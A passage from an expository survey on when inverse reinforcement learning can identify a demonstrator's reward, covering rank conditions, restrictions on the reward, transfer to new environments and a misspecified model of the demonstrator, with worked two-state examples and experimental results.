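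The learner can partly check the restriction against the data. Suppose button 2 is stiff, so that pressing it lowers the demonstrator's reward by 0.5 in either place. The demonstrator now presses towards B 52 per cent of the time in A and 74 per cent in B. A state-only reward would make these percentages equal, because the advantage of B over A counts equally in both places. When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

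The restriction does not help with exogenous variables such as the weather, because they cancel out of the differences between the tables.

Fu, Luo and Levine relied on state-only rewards in adversarial IRL, their 2018 method for learning rewards that carry over to other environments. They also gave a condition on the dynamics, decomposability, under which such a reward can be identified. Cao and colleagues later found that the condition's requirements on the available actions were imprecise and, on some readings, too weak. In their corrected version, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The same holds under random dynamics if each state offers as many actions with independent effects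 as it has possible next states.

The links matter because they let the learner compare states. When one action leads to x and another to y, the demonstrator's choice between them reveals v(x) − v(y), and chains of such comparisons give every difference in v. But the demonstrator must have a choice. If there is only one action and it leads to a random state, the learner finds out nothing about v, even though all the states are linked.

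The condition fails, for example, for a piece on a chessboard that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. From a black square it can only reach white squares, and from a white square only black ones, so it never chooses between a black square and a white one. Adding c to the reward on black squares and subtracting c/γ from the reward on white ones changes no decision, because each gain cancels the discounted loss that follows it. If the piece could stand still on just one black square, it could choose there between staying on black and moving to white, and the ambiguity would disappear.

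### Deterministic environments with a deadline

Standing still also matters in a result from Kim and colleagues' *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which allows the reward to depend on the action. The paper instead assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the demonstrator has a fixed number of steps, and that the reward function does not change from step to step.

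A deadline helps because the learner sees the demonstrator weigh immediate reward against future reward with different numbers of steps left, even though the dynamics stay the same. On the last step there is no future reward to consider, so the demonstrator's choice depends only on the immediate reward, just as it would if the buttons did nothing. The last press therefore distinguishes the true reward from the rival.

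Under deterministic dynamics and λ = 1, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the demonstrator takes one route about 2.7 times as often as another from the same start, the first route's total reward is 1 higher. Demonstrations therefore determine the totals up to a constant. Recovering the individual rewards from these totals is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that list each basket's contents but give only the total price. This requires sufficiently varied baskets, just as recovering the rewards requires an environment that allows sufficiently varied trajectories.

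Kim and colleagues express this as a condition on a graph. Each combination of state and action is a point, with an arrow to every combination that can follow it. If every point can be reached from every other, then some deadline is long enough to identify the reward up to a constant if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. On the chessboard every loop has an even length, so the condition fails. The condition holds if at least one action in one state leaves the agent where it is, because that creates a loop of length 1.

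When the condition holds, the agent could be at any point of the graph after some number of steps, and a deadline twice that long is sufficient. The test for this condition uses Denardo's 1977 algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of the loop lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows. Kim and colleagues offer a slower test for graphs where some points cannot be reached from others. Passing that test guarantees identification, but a failure is inconclusive.

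A neuroscientist might want to infer what a male mouse values from how it moves through a maze containing cheese, traps and the scent of females. One recommendation is to design the maze so that the mouse can stay still. This is much cheaper than building a second maze, but the mouse would have to know when the trial ends and plan accordingly. The researcher would also need the mouse's choice probabilities for each possible number of remaining steps, which takes many separate trials.

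Kim and colleagues left the case of random dynamics open, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to it. For each possible sequence of actions, they compute the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state before the deadline. The reward is identified up to a constant if these lists of times have rank |S|, the agent can be in any state just before the deadline, and the learner knows the reward for the agent's final state. Loops of length 1 are unnecessary. In one of their examples, A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, so the loops have lengths 2 and 3, and a deadline of seven steps is enough.

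### Known features

A researcher may know what the demonstrator cares about without knowing how much. The reward is then a weighted sum of known features, and the learner only has to find the weights. Demonstrations in a single environment determine these weights up to a constant reward if no non-constant combination of the features is a shaping term.

The stiff button example meets this requirement. Let the features be "in B" and "pressing button 2", so that the reward can include a penalty for pressing the button, which a state-only reward could not. The log ratio of button 2 to button 1 is 0.07 in A and −1.07 in B. The advantage of being in B next raises the log ratio in A and lowers it in B by the same amount, so it cancels when the learner averages the two. The average, −0.5, is the penalty for pressing button 2. Half the difference between the log ratios is 0.57, the discounted advantage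 of B, from which the learner can work out that being in B earns a reward of 1.

Rolland and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for two environments. They add d columns to the matrix of the rank condition, one for each feature, so the unknowns are 2|S| values and d weights. The features must be independent of each other. If some combination of them is constant, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination is constant, the features cannot represent a constant bonus, so a rank of 2|S| + d determines the reward exactly, including its level.

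They applied the theorem to their model of a firm's investment, where the rank without features had been 552, short of the 799 needed. They restricted the reward to three features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. Sales appear in a company's income statement and capital in its balance sheet. With these features the rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and the learner recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

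The result depended heavily on the restriction. An unrestricted reward has 8,000 unknown numbers in this model (400 states by 20 investment choices), and the features reduce them to three. Computing the sales feature also requires the curvature of the production function, which measures how quickly extra capital stops paying off, and the learner received the correct value. The model defines the true reward as a sum of exactly these features, but a real manager might also care about the size of the firm or next quarter's bonus.

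### Rewards that change rarely or combine few features

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do not require the learner to know the features. They consider one environment with a deadline, but let the reward change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, because the learner can choose a new value for every state at every step. They pick a simple sequence of rewards from all those that fit the demonstrations.

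A reward can be simple in the sense that it changes as few times as possible. An algorithm can find such a reward by working backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch of time that a single reward can explain, then repeats the process on the time before that stretch. Shehab and colleagues proved that this method finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time. Their theorem does not guarantee that the reward within each stretch is the true one.

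The other version assumes that the rewards at all times combine the same few features, without specifying what those features are. If each column of a table lists the rewards at one time, the number of features needed is the table's rank. Minimising rank is hard, so this version minimises the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute that a computer can minimise efficiently.

They tested both on a 5 × 5 grid with five actions and 50 steps. In the first experiment, the reward changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found every change. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million trajectories to find every change in all ten trials. It found 3.5 changes on average with 1 million trajectories, and 1.1 with 200,000. It needed this much data partly because it allowed for estimation error at a strict confidence level of 99.99 per cent. With less data, it returns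 a simpler reward than the true one.

The second experiment tested transfer. The agent was rewarded for being at home or at a source of water, and the weights on these two goals drifted over time. The learner received the exact policy from an open grid, inferred the reward and planned in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that usually trap the agent. Shehab and colleagues compared their method with a 2022 method that assumes the weights follow a random walk, and with maximum-entropy IRL from 2008, which was given the true features but assumes a constant reward. The table shows the log-likelihood of the behaviour that the true reward would produce, where values closer to zero are better.

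| Reward used for planning | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few unknown features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Random-walk weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Reward that never changes | −1.324 | −1.328 |

Both older methods learned rewards that depended only on the state, as the true reward did, so a correct restriction to state-only rewards was not enough for good transfer. The 2008 method also wrongly assumed that the reward did not change. The new method's prior was true in this test, and the experiment does not show how the method would perform if the demonstrator's reward combined many features.

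### Demonstrators with different discount factors

Two demonstrators with the same reward and dynamics but different levels of patience (discount factors) can take the place of two environments. Rolland and colleagues proved that such demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the differences between the actions' transition tables have rank |S| − 1. This is the same condition as for state-only rewards, but here the reward may depend on the action in any way.

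The proof is short. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ give the same shaping term for the two demonstrators. With Tₐ for the transition table of action a,

w₁ − w₂ = Tₐ(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. The rank condition then implies that γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is a constant c. The average of a constant over next states is the same constant, so w₁ − w₂ also equals c. Together, the two equations give (γ₁ − γ₂)w₁ = (1 − γ₂)c, and since the discount factors differ, w₁ is constant.

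In the two-place example, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 makes someone with the true reward press towards B 71 per cent of the time instead of 62. Someone with the rival reward would do so only 33 per cent of the time, because the bonus of 2 for moving to B no longer makes up for what follows. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward of their 100-square grid by changing only the discount factor.

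Finding such a pair of people is harder. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. simulated their demonstrators, so they could give them identical rewards. Real people who differ in patience may also differ in taste, and the learner would then attribute the difference in taste to the discount factor. A researcher could instead observe one person twice, telling them before the second session that each step may be the last. If the person believes this and takes it fully into account, a one-in-five chance of stopping at each step multiplies their discount factor by 0.8.

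The learner must also know the discount factors. If the patient demonstrator's is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8, the equations still have a solution, but the recovered reward includes a false penalty of 0.17 for moving from A to B. If the learner assumes 0.6, the false penalty is 1.5, more than the whole reward for being in B. The learner could not detect the mistake from the data. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume a discount factor rather than estimate it. Rawat and Rust cite two ways of estimating it. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that certain restrictions on the reward identify the discount factor, provided that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that data from experts with different planning horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

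### Restrictions in econometrics

Economists faced the same ambiguity in models of dynamic discrete choice, which have almost the same mathematics as IRL with an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) showed this ambiguity before Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Economists would call the state-only assumption an exclusion restriction because it excludes the action from the reward.

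One common solution is to write the reward as a formula with a few unknown parameters. Another is to fix the reward of one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action. A researcher might set the reward for doing nothing to zero. The demonstrations leave one number undetermined for each state, so fixing these rewards lets the learner calculate all the others.

Sometimes the whole reward is known. A tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) assigned 1 to winning and 0 to losing. They could then infer from where the players chose to serve what the players believed about how each serve affected their chances of winning.

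Anchoring an action is harmless in a problem with only one decision, because only the differences between rewards in the same state affect the choice. It can go badly wrong when the agent must also consider future rewards. Suppose the learner in the two-place example fixes the reward for button 1 at zero in both places. The calculation then gives button 2 a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B, which fits the demonstrator's percentages perfectly. But once the electrician has swapped the buttons, an agent with this reward goes to A and stays there, pressing button 2, even though the demonstrator wanted to be in B.

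### What happens when the restriction is false

Rawat and Rust make the same objection in general terms. If the assumed reward for the anchor action is wrong, the other estimated rewards will be wrong too, and the model's predictions for a new environment may fail even though it fits the observed behaviour perfectly. A false restriction produces a single wrong reward with no sign of the error, whereas learning without restrictions would at least show that many rewards fit the data.

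This is more serious when the data could not have contradicted the restriction. An anchor action fits any policy, so no demonstrations in that environment can contradict it. State-only rewards and small sets of features fit only some policies, and the stiff button example showed how a learner might notice a violation, but some violations can't be detected from the data. If the demonstrator had the rival reward, a learner who assumed a state-only reward would fit the percentages exactly and conclude that the demonstrator wanted to be in B. After the swap, acting on that conclusion would give a regret of 7 units of the demonstrator's reward from either starting place, compared with 1 in the original example, where the learner wrongly adopted the rival.

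Supporters of a restricted reward can reply that learning from varied environments also rests on assumptions that may be false, such as that the reward stays the same and that the demonstrator has fully adapted to each environment. They can add that the features of a reward are often already recorded, as a firm's sales and capital are, and that a person can inspect a reward with three meaningful weights more easily than a table of 8,000 numbers.

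This reply is convincing for firms and tennis players, because rules or accounts list most of what matters, but it is weaker for a person tidying a kitchen, because nobody has written down that person's reasons for handling a glass carefully. A second environment can also test a restriction that the first could not. After the swap, the learner with the anchored reward would expect the demonstrator to head for A, and a few presses would show that this prediction was wrong.

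## The case for rewards that are good enough for the intended environments

Demonstrations cannot show whether someone loves or hates the rain itself, but an agent acting on that person's behalf doesn't need to know, because no plan can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues conclude that identifying the reward up to a constant is often more than a learner needs. The learned reward only has to produce the right behaviour in the environments where an agent will use it.

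### When two environments are enough for a third

Suppose a learner has watched entropy-regularised demonstrators in environments 1 and 2 and wants to act in environment 3, whose dynamics it knows. In the terms of Rolland and colleagues, environments 1 and 2 generalise to environment 3 if every reward that fits both sets of demonstrations leads to optimal behaviour in environment 3. They proved that this is so exactly when

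rank(M₁₂₃) = rank(M₁₂) + |S|.

M₁₂ is the matrix from the rank condition for environments 1 and 2, and M₁₂₃ is the matrix for all three. Including environment 3 adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. Demonstrations there would always supply at least the |S| independent equations needed to solve for these values. If they would supply only those, the learner would learn nothing new about the reward from watching a demonstrator in environment 3. The learner can check this without any demonstrations in that environment.

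In the proof, a reward that fits the demonstrations in environments 1 and 2 differs from the true one by a term that counts as potential shaping in both. If every such term is also a shaping term in environment 3, the difference does not change behaviour there. If some term is not, adding it to the true reward gives another reward that fits all the demonstrations but leads to different behaviour in environment 3. Full identification is the special case where environments 1 and 2 share only constant shaping terms, which do not change behaviour in any environment.

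Adding weather to the example of the two places can show this. Button 1 stays and button 2 moves, and each day brings rain or sun at random, regardless of the day before. Being in B is worth 2 in rain and nothing in sun, and being in A is always worth nothing. The demonstrator chooses tomorrow's place before knowing tomorrow's weather, so only B's average value over the weather matters. If it rains half the time, that average is 1, and the demonstrator chooses B 62 per cent of the time. A second demonstrator, to whom B is worth 1 in any weather, does the same. If it rains nine days in ten, the average rises to 1.8 and the first demonstrator chooses B 71 per cent of the time, while the second stays at 62 per cent.

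The two climates give the learner two different averages of the same two numbers, so it can work out what heading for B is worth in each kind of weather. It can then predict that the demonstrator will press towards B 52 per cent of the time in a climate where it rains one day in ten.

The ranks lead to the same conclusion. There are now four states, one for each combination of place and weather. The two climates give a rank of 5, and full identification would require 7. The learner cannot tell whether the demonstrator likes rain for its own sake, and it cannot tell the true reward from the earlier alternative, which attached rewards to the buttons. Adding any other climate raises the rank to 9, which is 5 + 4, so the condition holds and the learned reward is good enough for every climate. Adding an environment with the buttons swapped raises the rank to 10, so the condition fails and the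 learned reward is not good enough for that environment.

Rolland and colleagues also asked when demonstrators with two discount factors in one environment are enough to predict behaviour under any other discount factor. Two are enough if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same states with the same probabilities. An action that leaves the whole state unchanged always commutes. They found that a third discount factor would have revealed more about the reward in a three-state environment where the actions do not commute. The prediction still worked on their grid, where the moves fail to commute only at the edges.

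### The windy gridworld

Rolland and colleagues tested the idea on a windy grid of 100 squares. The wind blows in one of four directions and pushes the agent one square further after each move. A state combines a square and a wind direction, so there are 400 states. The environments differed only in how likely each wind direction was. Because the wind is an exogenous variable, meaning the agent's actions don't affect it, demonstrations cannot identify the reward no matter how many winds they cover.

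In Rolland and colleagues' experiment, each new demonstrator up to the fourth narrowed the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and additional demonstrators did not narrow it further. The reward recovered from four demonstrators still differed from the true one by more than a constant. But when they used it to plan under a wind distribution that no demonstrator had faced, the resulting policy matched the one that the true reward produces.

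They conjectured that the number four is linked to the number of directions the wind can take. The reasoning about rain and sun supports this. A demonstrator choosing between two squares must average over the four possible winds, weighted by probability. That average depends on four unknowns, which the learner can work out from the averages under four sufficiently different wind distributions. Any new wind distribution is then a weighted combination of the four observed ones (some weights may be negative), so the learner can calculate its average too. With three demonstrators, one combination of the unknowns would remain undetermined, and the averages for most new wind distributions would depend on it.

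The number of values is therefore an upper limit on how many demonstrators are needed, and fewer may be enough. In the model of a firm's investment, productivity had 20 levels, but two sizes of productivity shock were enough to predict behaviour under shocks 15 times larger than the larger of the two.

Like the experiments on the grid without wind, this one used exact policies and dynamics, so it confirms only the theorem. All the demonstrators also had the same controls, so the learner still couldn't separate the reward for a move from the value of where it leads. The recovered reward could therefore fail if someone reversed the controls.

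### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner whose environments fail the test can still estimate the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits the demonstrations, instead of choosing one reward. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli and colleagues, 2021) and a series of later papers take this approach. Under the usual guarantee for such an estimate, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) explains, every reward in the true set is close to one in the estimated set, and vice versa. The estimated set therefore contains a reward close to the demonstrator's, but the guarantee does not determine which policy the learner should follow in a new environment where rewards in the set lead to different policies.

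*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of deciding how to act in a new environment when a set of rewards fits the demonstrations. The most common is to pick any reward from the set and act on it. This works if the learner happens to pick the demonstrator's reward or one that agrees with it in the new environment, but it has often failed in experiments.

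A cautious learner instead chooses the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all the rewards in the set. It has to limit the size of the rewards first, because the full set is unbounded and would make the largest regret infinite for every policy. The policy's regret in the new environment is then guaranteed not to exceed the minimized value, provided that the demonstrator's reward lies within the limits.

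The swapped-buttons example shows how far this guarantee limits regret. Suppose the learner has seen the demonstrator only before the swap and considers only rewards between −1 and 1. Under some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, heading for B after the swap is better by about 1.2 per press, and under others heading for A is better by 1.5. The cautious policy heads for B on 44 per cent of presses, which keeps its regret to at most 1.3 under any of these rewards. Under the true reward its regret is 0.56, compared with 1 for an agent that acts on the rival reward. If the learner allows rewards between −2 and 2, the guaranteed maximum doubles to about 2.7 and the policy moves closer to choosing A and B equally often.

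So the guarantee depends on limits that the demonstrations do not supply. Lazzati and Metelli add that the cautious policy is generally hard to compute, because finding the worst reward for a policy means maximising a convex function.

### Acting on the average reward

Lazzati and Metelli prefer a learner that minimises its average regret over the set of rewards. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest average regret is the one that is optimal for the average reward. The learner therefore only has to find the set's centroid and plan with it.

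The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They therefore place the limits instead on the state values and on how much worse each action is than the best one, which gives the same weight to every policy the demonstrator might show. They do not claim that people's rewards follow this distribution.

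With these weights, the centroid for an entropy-regularised demonstrator who can reach every state is log π(a|s), up to rescaling. Every reward that fits the demonstrations is λ log π(a|s) plus a shaping term, and the shaping terms cancel in the average because the limits on the state values are symmetric around zero. For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid in the visited states is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action.

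In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal for the demonstrator's reward. In a new environment, it gives the lowest average regret over the rewards that fit the demonstrations, but the regret under the demonstrator's actual reward can still be high. After the swap, planning with the centroid incurs a regret of 1, the same as copying the policy.

This holds beyond the example because the centroid is essentially the reward for repeating the observed actions. The learner can compute it easily from the demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics. But it would therefore be the same whatever the buttons did in the original environment, so it doesn't indicate whether the demonstrator pressed a button for its own sake or for where it led.

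The centroid improves on plain copying when the demonstrator visited only some of the states, because an agent that plans with it can return to those states and continue from there. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid on a 10 × 10 grid whose arrow buttons worked backwards in the new environment. The resulting policies mostly repeated the demonstrators' button presses, as the formulas suggest. Whether that is the right behaviour depends on what the demonstrators wanted.

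The choice between these rules no longer matters once the learner has seen demonstrations in environments that satisfy the rank condition, because any reward left in the feasible set is then good enough.

### Why small, unlisted changes require the full reward

The opposing view rests on the theorem that a learned reward must be identified up to a constant to transfer exactly under every small change to the dynamics. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for entropy-regularised demonstrators and some similar ones. The proof also covers demonstrators who must obey constraints, such as a limit on the time spent in certain places, and there the learned reward must also work under all settings of those limits.

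The proof uses a pair of environments much like the two places before and after the swap. In both, the states form a line. In one environment, action 1 stays put and action 2 moves one state along the line, and in the other their effects are swapped. This pair satisfies the rank condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then mix a small share τ of each environment into the original dynamics, so that, for example, one step in a thousand follows the line environment instead.

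The two mixtures satisfy the rank condition if a determinant, which is a polynomial in τ, is not zero. The polynomial is not zero at τ = 1, so it has only finitely many zeros, and the condition holds for arbitrarily small shares τ. For these shares, a reward that transfers exactly to both mixtures can differ from the true reward only by a constant. The same argument shows that an arbitrarily small adjustment turns any two environments into a pair that satisfies the rank condition.

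Constraints also make the reward ambiguous. Suppose a demonstrator would like to choose an action nearly always but may choose it at most 75 per cent of the time. Raising the reward for that action would not change the demonstrations while the limit applies, so they cannot reveal how strongly the demonstrator prefers it. An agent needs that information if it will act after the limit is lifted. A new environment can therefore differ from the old one in its rules as well as its dynamics.

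The theorem concerns exact transfer, but a reward that does not transfer exactly may still lead to little loss of performance, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's own experiment. On a grid of 36 squares, a demonstrator collected a reward of 0.5 per step on two squares and had to limit its time in two marked areas. One learner allowed rewards only on the squares along the edge, a restriction that was enough to identify the reward. A second allowed a reward on any square, so it could not identify the reward. When both planned without the limits, the first lost practically nothing and the second lost 0.0017. A third learner also allowed a reward on any square but ignored the limits while learning, and it lost 0.59. The dynamics did not change in this test, so it does not show how the learners would have done with different controls.

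### Whether anyone can list the deployment environments in advance

The 2023 theorem and the success in the windy gridworld are compatible because they concern very different sets of environments. The possible winds are described by four probabilities that must sum to 1, so only three numbers are free to vary. The dynamics of the same grid have 638,400 free numbers, 399 for each combination of state and action, and the theorem requires transfer under small changes to any of them. Some of those changes would let the agent's moves influence the wind. A designer who insists on full identification therefore spends effort guarding against environments that no agent will meet.

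The case for learning a reward that is only good enough for the intended environments is strong when the designer knows what can change. For example, a government predicting the effect of a new car tax knows that the tax rate will differ and can reasonably assume that driving will work as before. It can list the intended environments and test whether the demonstrations cover them.

The argument is weaker when the designer has to guess which environments the robot will face. In the example with rain, a learner that had observed two climates could check every other climate, pass the test each time, and still go to the wrong place once someone had rewired the buttons. The test would not detect this problem because it covers only the environments the designer thought to include. It also requires the transition probabilities of each environment. Someone who sends a robot into other people's kitchens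 has neither a complete list of kitchens nor a model of each one. Full identification is attractive there because it requires no list.

Even a designer with a complete list of the intended environments may need varied demonstrations. Bergerault and colleagues share the view that a learned reward need only preserve what matters at deployment, and they study games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In their main example, rangers choose how to patrol a reserve and want to predict what poachers will do. The rangers' strategy serves as the environment. They proved that for some games, no method based on responses to only one strategy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the strategy it recommends will lose less than a certain fixed amount, however many responses are recorded. If the rangers can vary their patrols while they learn, their loss can shrink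 roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of responses they observe.

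## The objection that the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

Every result so far relies on a formula for how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. The rank condition, for example, assumes an entropy-regularised demonstrator, whose mistakes are random. Real people also forget things, plan badly and overvalue the near future, and random noise does not capture these systematic errors. Critics of IRL argue that varied environments cannot help a learner whose formula is wrong, because it will misinterpret the behaviour in every environment.

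### Explanations that no environment can separate

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models the demonstrator as a reward and a planner, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner sees only the policy. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can return the observed policy whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

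In the two-button example, the demonstrator heads for B and stays there. They may like B and plan well, or they may dislike B and plan as badly as possible, always doing what would suit someone with the opposite taste. An assistant that believed the second explanation would take them to A and keep them there, which would be the worst possible policy for them if the first explanation were true.

Observing the demonstrator in every possible environment would not determine both its planner and its reward. Let p be the true planner and R the true reward, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward the way p would treat its negative. Then −p with the reward −R produces the same policy as p with R in every environment, because the two minus signs cancel. Both explanations predict that the demonstrator will switch buttons after the swap.

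Varied environments rule out some strange explanations. Before the swap, the demonstrator might have been a short-sighted person who enjoyed pressing 2 in A and 1 in B. That person would keep pressing the same buttons after the swap, so a few presses would rule out this explanation. But a planner that ignores the reward and lists what to do in each environment fits all the behaviour, as does the negated pair.

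A preference for simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores rewards, or the true planner and reward with both negated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program that produces the true pair needs one short step to apply the planner to the reward, which gives the observed policy, and another to turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards. This explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one, and negating the true pair adds only two minus signs. The result holds for any programming language that can express these steps briefly, though one could invent a language where it fails because the true pair is a single character.

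Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation is much longer than the simplest one because it must specify each bias precisely. In a 2004 experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details, and someone would have to decide which are biases and which are tastes.

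People make such decisions about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. A researcher who assumes an entropy-regularised demonstrator is also making a normative assumption. Few people would object to assuming that demonstrators do not systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Once the planner is fixed, the rank condition works as before, so the practical question is how closely the assumed planner must match the real one.

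### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about the demonstrator the standard models tolerate. They count an error as harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one in the environment where the demonstrations were given. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no errors. The most robust model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the value of taking it and then acting optimally. It recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and chooses the best actions most often.

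The entropy-regularised model falls in between. Its demonstrator values having several good options later, so they may favour an action that does not maximise reward. If the learner is wrong only about λ, the weight on randomness, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly in that environment.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a summary for general readers, Skalse and Abate (2023) find the result for the discount factor somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose its value arbitrarily.

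The 2022 analysis treats a reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it cannot distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate therefore measured errors with a distance between rewards that Skalse and others had introduced in 2023. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred reward and the true one.

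For example, someone who barely prefers B might press towards it 50.1 per cent of the time. A learner that estimated 49.9 per cent would infer that they prefer A. The learned ranking would be completely reversed, but the demonstrator would lose little in that environment, because they hardly cared where they were. The distance doesn't show how small the loss is, because it measures the loss as a share of what was at stake.

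The theorem about discount factors is more worrying. If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance can reach 0.5. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by 0.51 and the learner assumes 0.5. Demonstrations in one environment leave the learner free to add any shaping term v(s) − 0.5·v(s′), including one with v(A) = 1,000 and v(B) = 0. For an agent that discounts by 0.51, this term does not fully cancel over time and leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every press that ends in A, more than enough to outweigh the reward for being in B.

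A second environment helps if the pair satisfies the rank condition. The learner can then no longer choose v freely, so the small error in the discount factor is not multiplied by an arbitrary number. For any given demonstrator, the error in the reward shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, though it can still be large if the two environments barely satisfy the condition. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward might also avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

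Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the reward by a few parameters and assume that the data would identify those parameters if the assumed model of the demonstrator were right. Their first result is negative and applies to continuous actions, such as setting an engine's thrust. For any data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of the actions in the data and almost nothing else. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so closely.

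To exclude such cases, they assume that the policy is strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the true and assumed policies).

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving this average halves the bound, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter guarantee.

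Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often it holds. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The assumption also fails for unrestricted rewards, because moving along a shaping direction does not change the policy in that environment, so there is no curvature. The guarantee therefore applies only after restricting the reward or changing the environment has removed the ambiguity.

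The bound can also be very loose. For a demonstrator who misjudges the dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2kR/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the demonstrator's believed probabilities, where k is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000.

The errors in their experiments were much smaller. In three gridworlds, a simulated demonstrator could stop at a waypoint for a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with an unknown, larger reward. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others were too impatient. In both cases, small differences between the true and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred reward for the goal. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game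 where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training.

They then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. As the learner's model of the player moved step by step from a near-optimal policy to this human policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and its model moved straight towards the right answer. Researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour do not know which changes will bring it closer to the right answer.

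### When the demonstrator does not adapt to the new environment

Changing the environment can make the model of the demonstrator worse. The demonstrator may not know the new dynamics, may be less skilled in them, or may want something different there. For example, the ten Lunar Lander players generally failed to allow for gravity. This mattered most in the two versions of the game where the pad was off to one side, because the players crashed before they reached it. Their bias was hard to see when the pad was in the middle.

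The two-place example shows how a learner would misinterpret such behaviour. Before the swap, the demonstrator presses towards B 62 per cent of the time. The learner knows the new wiring and wrongly assumes the demonstrator knows it too, is as careful as before and has the same tastes. The table gives the reward the learner infers from both environments together, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5.

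| The demonstrator after the swap | Presses towards B | Inferred reward for being in B | Inferred bonus for the old buttons | Where an agent with this reward goes after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has adapted fully | 62% | 1 | 0 | B |
| Chooses more randomly (λ = 2) | 56% | 0.75 | 0.125 | B |
| Does not know which button does what | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | No preference |
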